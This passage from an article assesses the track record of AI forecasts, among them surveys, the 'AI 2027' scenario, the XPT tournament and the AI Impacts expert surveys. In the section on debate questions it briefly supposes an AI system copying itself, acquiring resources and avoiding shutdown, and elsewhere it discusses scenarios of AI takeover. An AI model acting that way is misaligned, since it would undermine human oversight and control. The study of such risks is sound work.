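| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 percent below the final result, and the median from after it was about 10 percent too high. The 24 percent and the final score also aren't quite comparable, since the 24 percent came from OpenAI's own tests and the final score came from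 Epoch AI's, which often give lower numbers.

On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. A few dozen participants explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely mistakes in their explanations. Some participants judged that the benchmark was hard but didn't extrapolate the existing trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny.

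Participants were fairly well calibrated on the five benchmarks. On average, 81 percent of their ranges contained the result, against a target of 80 percent. The average for revenue and public concern was only 65 percent, though that is still closer to the target than the COVID-19 experts came in April 2020. But only about a third of the AI forecasters gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

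Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50 percent each time. This is weak evidence of poor skill, because there were only three questions and one company decided them all. The weapons forecast was the clearest mistake, and participants seem to have made it because they doubted that models could give much help to people with only basic training.

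Perhaps the most useful result for judging AI timelines is that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well on benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The first group tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still put human-level AI decades away, because they think benchmarks measure progress towards it poorly. A year of benchmark results therefore doesn't show which group to believe about the arrival date.

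### Do forecasters still overestimate everything except benchmarks?

Forecasters' mistakes in an earlier tournament seemed to follow a simple pattern. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each result fell within the range the combined Metaculus forecast had predicted. If forecasts have no bias, about a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of the range, a tenth in the next, and so on.

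The results passed this test as a whole but not when split by category. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that error could have been chance. AI seemed to be improving quickly on benchmarks while its wider importance lagged behind.

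Prieto doubted this picture. The computing questions included one about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations unrelated to AI. The number of papers published over six months may depend largely on conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon afterwards.

The forecasts weren't very good overall. They beat a guess spread evenly over the possible range on about 70 percent of questions, and their average score was well below Metaculus's usual standard, despite prize money. They were no worse on questions about two years ahead than on those less than a year ahead, which is encouraging, although two years is short compared with most AI timelines. Forecasters on Hypermind, another prediction site, also did poorly on benchmarks. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the result on MMLU, a broad test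 of knowledge, was far outside their predicted range, as the results on both MMLU and the maths benchmark MATH had been the year before.

The newer results don't fit this pattern. Participants in the AI Digest survey underestimated revenue more than any other quantity, while their benchmark forecasts were mostly close. The superforecasters' revenue forecast in Todd's table was also too low. The AI Digest survey had supplied an outdated starting figure for revenue, but this explains only part of its participants' error. They often assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Tripling from the roughly $6.4 billion that Epoch AI calculates for the end of 2024 would have given about $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

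The group of people answering had also changed, which makes the two sets of forecasts harder to compare. Even though the AI Digest participants were unusually confident about AI, they expected only about half the actual revenue. They overestimated public concern, as in the older pattern. Forecasters now seem to underestimate how much customers will pay for AI, while changes in the wider economy and in public opinion have stayed small.

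### Forecasters who grade themselves

Since 2018 the investor Nathan Benaich and colleagues have ended the annual State of AI Report (2026) with predictions for the next 12 months, which they grade a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Their success rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent if a partly right prediction counts as half a hit. How partly right predictions are scored matters more for the latest batch, which had two hits, five partly right predictions and three misses. Its success rate is 20 percent if only hits count and 45 percent with half credit.

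The 48 percent hit rate is hard to judge because the predictions come without probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Benaich's team argues that most of them concerned unlikely events, such as a particular company deal collapsing. If each had a 20 percent chance, we would expect about 14 hits from 69, and 33 would be an excellent record. If each had an even chance, 33 would be slightly below average. An outsider could supply the missing baseline by assigning a probability to every prediction on the day of publication.

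The team often predicted the right direction but the wrong date. In 2018 it predicted that Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Up to the 2024 report, its predictions about companies' products and behaviour scored 75 percent, counting half points, compared with 38 percent each for geopolitics and investment. Those last two topics had only four predictions each.

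The newest set ends with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that this forecast doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will grade it in a year's time. Other public statements are vaguer still. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre as saying that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. Warnings like this can influence people for years without ever affecting the track record of the person who gave them.

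Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made ten predictions for 2026 with probabilities. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI had an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave a 20 percent chance. In August, she published a progress check on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
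|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Match a top player's results after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2 | not done |
| Organising events | Plan a child's birthday party | unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | not done |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | not done |
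| Maths | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | arguably done |

Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but the table doesn't show that her probabilities were wrong. They implied that about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by December. If her probabilities were perfectly calibrated and the tasks were independent, all five easier tasks would still be done by then a third of the time.

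Grading the predictions also took judgment. Cotra used two AI models to help, and they gave conflicting answers on whether an AI agent had already organised a birthday party without anyone reporting it. The maths prediction is ambiguous because AI agents had proved new results, but some people doubted that the agents could write these up well enough for a journal. Cotra also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI, so she did not automatically raise her probabilities for much more extreme milestones.

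### Daniel Kokotajlo and "AI 2027"

Some forecasters have become influential because of their records. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites "impressive forecasting records" as one reason to take predictions of imminent superintelligence seriously. He links to the record of Daniel Kokotajlo, who published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year sketch of AI development, in August 2021.

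The sketch appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed, and that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* calls the sketch "frighteningly accurate".

Checking the predictions one by one gives a good but less dramatic result. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for the years 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 correct, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Five of the seven errors were about 2024, the furthest year. One of the most impressive hits was an estimate of how much computing power the largest training run would use by 2024. The grader acknowledges spending only about an hour on the task, relying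 mostly on intuition, and changing some scores after comments from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent.

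These percentages depend heavily on how the graders combine their measurements. The February figure gives each category equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75 percent, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. SWE-bench scores rose much more slowly than forecast, from 72 percent to 74.5 percent in mid-2025 instead of to 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at $20 billion, and by September 2026 Anthropic's was about $65 billion, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the largest company at that point.

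Progress in time horizons was at 66 percent of the pace on the graph published with the scenario, but the AI Futures Project explains that this graph contained an error. Progress was at 104 percent of the pace in a corrected version. The scenario scored only 17 percent on how much AI speeds up research. One author told Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of how large the speed-up already was in April 2025. Nobody can observe that speed-up directly.

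The AI Futures Project also uses the grade to make new forecasts. In the scenario, AI automates coding at about the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75 percent of that pace, this would take 1.75/0.75, or about 2.3 years, until mid-2027. At 60 percent, it would take 2.9 years, until early 2028. This is a sensible way to learn from a partial record, but it assumes that the later stages will be delayed by the same proportion as the early ones.

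By November, METR had estimated that AI was substantially accelerating Anthropic's research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of "AI 2027". Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4 percent. Eleven days after the update, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths in "AI 2027" with those of tasks that AI completes in real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found the scenario's figures more than 110 times too high.

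Both comparisons can be right, because METR's time horizon, which the scenario used, is measured on tidy test tasks, and real work is much messier. Whether "AI 2027" has been accurate so far depends on which quantity the reader cares about. The least certain part of the scenario, in which AI research leads to superintelligence, can't be tested yet.

A change of opinion is also easily mistaken for a result. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Lifland wrote that his personal estimate of 2030 for a superhuman coder now looked better than the December 2028 date from the group's old model. By November he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. No superhuman coder had appeared in the meantime, so he had been judging one forecast by another. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) also gives mostly provisional grades to "Situational Awareness",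 a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It lists one of the essay's claims as wrong, four as open or too early to grade, and three as on track, though those three could still turn out wrong.

### How many would have been right by luck?

Suppose 100 people each make a bold prediction about AI that has a 5 percent chance of coming true by luck. About five will be right, and the chance that nobody is right is only 0.6 percent. Journalists will cover those five and ignore the rest. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted AI's recent success in mathematics, and that a prominent critic had called his forecast "pure fantasy". The forecast was remarkable, but people noticed it because it came true.

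To see how much a striking success like this should count, suppose that ten of 1,000 forecasters have real insight and a 50 percent chance of such a success, while the other 990 have a 5 percent chance. We would expect about five of the insightful forecasters and 50 of the others to succeed, so someone with one success has only about a 9 percent chance of being insightful. If everyone who succeeded then makes a second, unrelated prediction with the same odds, we would expect about 2.5 people from each group to succeed again, so someone with two successes has about a 50 percent chance of being insightful.

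Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is better evidence than one lucky prediction, since it made dozens of predictions that others could grade. Few people were writing detailed AI scenarios then, so it was less likely that one of them would succeed by luck. "AI 2027" is a fairer test in one respect, because he was already known for the essay when it came out, so readers did not pick him out afterwards. But the two tests are related, because both works assume rapid progress from larger models and better agents, and a few years of rapid progress would favour both.

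People can also select only a forecaster's failures. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people worried about AI risk deferred too much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the subject. Among other things, he cited failed early predictions, such as Yudkowsky's hope that his small group might build human-level AI by about 2010. Critics replied that Garfinkel had chosen unflattering examples, some from when Yudkowsky was very young. A list of someone's worst or best predictions doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out how many other predictions the person made.

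## Why do superforecasters and AI experts disagree about AI risk, and can accuracy settle it?

The XPT's organisers avoided this kind of selective scoring by choosing the questions in advance and recruiting people on both sides of the argument about AI risk. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports answers on AI risk from 88 superforecasters, so the figures must be swapped, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI.

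Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in mixed teams of superforecasters and experts. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the Institute offered prizes for good written reasons as well as for accuracy. Because waiting until 2100 to award prizes was impractical, the Institute rewarded people on questions about the years after 2030 for predicting what other participants would say.

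The table shows the median forecasts.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Members of each group disagreed with one another by far more than that. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' answers ranged from one in a thousand to near-certainty.

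Some of these differences may come from how people express small probabilities as numbers. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. The median was one in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement of the results, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

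Four months of discussion changed few minds. Participants who commented on the announcement partly blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details. About 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so many teams lost people who might have argued for the experts' side.

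The two groups disagreed less about what to do. Hadshar reports that both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent catastrophes.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

The method the Institute used for distant questions comes from Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In its original form it works like this:

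1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Each forecaster answers the question, knowing that the answer will be compared with the other team's median.
3. The organisers pay each forecaster more the closer the answer is to that median.

A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, because careful research is the best way to match their answer. But everyone could also win by agreeing on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three give the same number. Once they have settled on any of these answers, none of them gains by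 changing alone.

The lazy answers are no longer rewarded if Anna always does the research, the others know that someone in the group will, and everyone believes that careful research leads to the same number. The last assumption is hard to accept for AI risk, where people who have studied the subject for years give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

In a more general version of the model, forecasters want both to be right and to win the prize, so their best answer is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect the others to say. Karger and colleagues assume that everyone has an independent and unbiased estimate. Forecasters then have no reason to expect the others to be too high or too low, and the best answer is an honest one. Without that assumption, the best answer can differ from what the forecaster believes. For example, an expert who believes the risk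 is 20 percent, expects a median of 1 percent, and gives the prize three times as much weight as being right would do best to answer (20 + 3 × 1)/4, or 5.75 percent.

The XPT reduced this temptation by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. Participants could then state an unusual view without losing money. But the prize rewarded knowledge of other people's opinions, and nothing directly rewarded a good estimate of the risk.

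Forecasters might also ignore evidence that they think the other team lacks, so Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

To test the method, they asked 1,284 people online to predict ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One could win money for accuracy, another could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win it only by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. Participants gave a central estimate for each quantity and four other numbers marking out a range. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, with lower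 values meaning greater accuracy.

| Group | Error in central estimates | Error in all five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, scored against outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People's central estimates were about as accurate when they tried to match the panel as when they tried to match reality. Their five numbers taken together were slightly less accurate when they tried to match the panel, but that measure is flawed because it penalises each number for its distance from the outcome. People would therefore score best by giving the same number five times instead of an honest range.

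The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But anyone could look up the current oil price, and participants had good reason to think that superforecasters would predict it well a few weeks ahead. Predicting the panel's forecast was therefore almost the same task as predicting the outcome, which may not be true for human extinction.

Karger and colleagues' second study shows that forecasters can largely agree and still be inaccurate. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined forecast for deaths without a sudden policy change was 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. In fact, just under 379,000 people died in 2020, and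 almost 317,000 more had died by late September 2021. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the differences were small on average.

### Do people who understand others' views give better estimates?

XPT participants with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, tended to give lower risk estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median extinction risk by 2100 of 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. If people who predict others' forecasts well also predict the distant future well, this is evidence for the superforecasters' view.

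One reason to doubt it is that the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters better, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may have known what their friends would say.

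People who assume that others think as they do will also score better if their own views are typical. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about its long-range risks. That mistake would lower their reciprocal scores even if their own estimates of the danger were correct.

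### What the resolved questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, including four about what AI systems could do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had assigned to the progress that occurred.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
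| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters much more. The experts had given each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. If the questions were independent, that would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than a single question.

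Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their greater accuracy on AI may have been partly luck.

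Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than simple trend extrapolation. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which chance could easily explain. The educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The Institute then divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In its accuracy report, the Institute did find that more accurate members of the public tended to give lower risk estimates, perhaps because people who answer carelessly do badly on ordinary questions and also give rare events high probabilities.

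A correlation near zero doesn't prove that accuracy and beliefs about risk are unrelated. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant. Accuracy on 38 questions is also an imprecise measure of skill. Among the 2018 volunteers that Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu studied, accuracy on one half of the questions had a correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy on the other. If the XPT measured accuracy no more reliably, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.15, so the tournament could easily have missed a modest link, though it would probably have detected a strong one.

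The choice of questions also limited what the results could show. The participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. When two people give an event the same probability, its outcome gives no reason to trust one over the other, however much they disagree about 2100.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried to find better questions by asking the two sides to look for them together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which had 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts from the XPT. The organisers found the concerned participants by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, for recommendations, and then searching more widely for AI safety researchers and others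 who knew the subject.

The two sides debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view.

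| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the others moved so little. When both sides listed the best arguments for each position, each side's summary of the opposing case largely matched what the other side wrote. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be able to summarise an argument without fully understanding it.

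Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions whose answers might change people's minds, mostly by 2030. The organisers collected quick forecasts on 33 of them and more careful ones on four. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about AI risk if it happened. The organisers used these answers to work out what each person should think if it did not happen.

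One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, sceptics would have a demonstration of something they had known only as a theory. If several more years passed without such a finding, the concerned group would worry less. Yet for the median pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5 percent.

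A forecaster who puts AI risk very low can't consistently think a large increase in that estimate is likely, by the same rule that limits swings in election forecasts. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance to later raising it to 1 percent or more, because with any higher chance the average of the possible future estimates would exceed 0.1 percent. A rare event could still change a sceptic's mind a great deal.

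For at least half the people in each group, the answer to some question was at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with someone who starts at 25 percent and gives reassuring news a 20 percent chance. The news would lower that person's estimate to 6.2 percent, and its absence would raise it to 29.7 percent. This is a substantial update for one person, but it does little to bring two people's estimates closer if they would respond to different news.

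That was often the case. The most informative questions for the concerned participants tended to be about research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, while those for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and evidence of AI systems seeking power. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which people often cite in this debate, were not very informative for either group. Both groups also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that many people's estimates depend partly on whom they trust.

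The organisers also considered questions that AI experts had proposed in a separate Institute project. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes that project, which generated 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

### Slow change or a new species

The superforecasters' low estimates may come from relying on base rates that don't hold for AI. Their record on the four AI tests supports this explanation, and so do the arguments in the 2023 project, where the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. But the concerned participants also used a base rate, pointing out that less intelligent species have often gone extinct after a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did when humans spread across the continents. The XPT results don't show which of these reference classes fits the risk of extinction.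 If the superforecasters were wrong about the pace of AI progress, that would be one reason to distrust their estimates, but those estimates also rested on other judgments, such as how hard it would be to kill people in remote places.

Good forecasters also disagree with one another about AI risk. A reader of the Institute's announcement noted that Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety had done unusually well in forecasting contests and gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. Metaculus put extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9 percent, five times the superforecasters' median. The reader acknowledged that these were only a few examples and that people in this community influence one another.

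The experts' high estimates may instead reflect who agreed to take part. About 42 percent of the XPT's experts, compared with 9 percent of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. People who already think human extinction is a serious possibility are probably more willing to spend months forecasting it. The XPT's AI experts are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

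Nuclear experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters. They put the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55 percent, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074 percent, which is close to the eightfold gap on AI. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for others. These numbers could arise because specialists worry more as a result of knowing more about the danger, or because people who worry more are more likely to become specialists.

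Superforecasters were also selected, mostly for their accuracy on questions that resolved within two years, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts won't be tested soon. They mention the strongest believers in AI risk, whose forecasts were extreme only at long range. But sceptics' long-range forecasts won't be tested soon either, so this habit could help keep both sides from changing their minds.

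### Danger given capability

Much of the dispute is about what powerful AI would do, and we can learn little about that from accurate forecasts of when it will arrive. After the XPT, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and domain experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

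Under the same assumption, the estimates for extinction by 2200 were much closer, at 3 and 7 percent. The 2023 project found a similar pattern. Both sides thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. They were also fairly close on whether, in the next thousand years, AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The sceptics gave this a 30 percent chance and the concerned group 40 percent.

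But the two groups expected events to unfold at very different speeds. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Many of the sceptics still took the risk seriously, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

In 2025 METR and the Institute separated forecasts of capability from forecasts of danger more directly in a pilot study with eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The researchers measured progress by how much more computing power older methods would have needed to match a newer model. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When participants assumed that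 AI systems could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median was 20.5 percent and the superforecasters' was 18 percent. Evidence of this ability would therefore settle most of their disagreement about acceleration.

It would not settle their disagreement about what happens next. Participants in the study estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' medians were above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. Assuming that progress had become three or even ten times as fast raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. With so few participants, the exact medians could easily have been different. Some of the remaining gap may also exist because the groups read the question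 differently. The experts generally took such fast progress to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were divided.

The Institute has since built a larger comparison of the two groups into LEAP, and many more XPT questions will resolve in 2030. The AI questions include whether Bostrom says AGI exists, how much the United States spends on computer research, and how much of its economy comes from software and information services. The answers should show which group better understands AI's progress and economic effects, but these are largely the subjects that participants in the 2023 project found least helpful for judging how dangerous AI will be.

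## What can surveys of experts tell a decision-maker?

A survey can reach far more AI specialists than the 30 or so who took part in the XPT. If the organisers publish enough detail, a reader can also check whom they asked, how they worded the questions and how widely the answers varied. Most surveys leave out the respondents' reasons and past accuracy, so a careful estimate gets the same weight as a guess.

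### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. Grace and colleagues asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences when there would be a 50 percent chance of human-level automation. They asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be fully automated.

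| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date when machines could do every task, and 2116, 69 years later, as the date when they could do every occupation. The gap is puzzling because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Respondents asked about occupations began by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and naming one they thought would be among the last to be automated. That may have reminded them of obstacles that a general question about tasks does not bring to mind. A minister who quotes 2047 as the experts' date should know that the same survey gave a much later date when the question was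 about occupations.

The date researchers forecast for tasks moved 14 years earlier between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or repeating an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. That habit doesn't explain the 2016 forecast, which was 45 years ahead. Nearly all of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, just after the release of ChatGPT, so researchers were probably reacting to events, though not necessarily by the right amount.

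The 2023 survey also asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median rose to 10 percent, although loss of control is only one way it could happen. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same kind of mistake about Poland in 1982, when they gave a specific scenario a higher probability than a broader one that included it.

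Critics of the extinction result point to the low response rate, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the extreme case where nobody who ignored the survey would have given such an answer, the 38 percent would fall to about 6 percent of everyone invited. Grace and colleagues replied that their invitation gave few clues about the questions, which makes such an extreme bias unlikely but can't rule out a milder one. There was some evidence of bias in the 2016 survey. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, note that the people who answered it had less experience and fewer citations than those who didn't, and that such people tended to expect human-level AI sooner.

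Some of the 2016 forecasts can now be checked, and some dates were too late while others were too early. Respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but language models were doing so by 2023. Their median date for AI matching the best students in the Putnam, a very hard university maths contest, was about 2050, but AI systems reached that level in 2025. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but robots couldn't do that by then. Respondents seem to have been too cautious about mathematics and too hopeful about physical work, so moving all their dates earlier or later would not have fixed the forecasts.

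### A panel that answers every month

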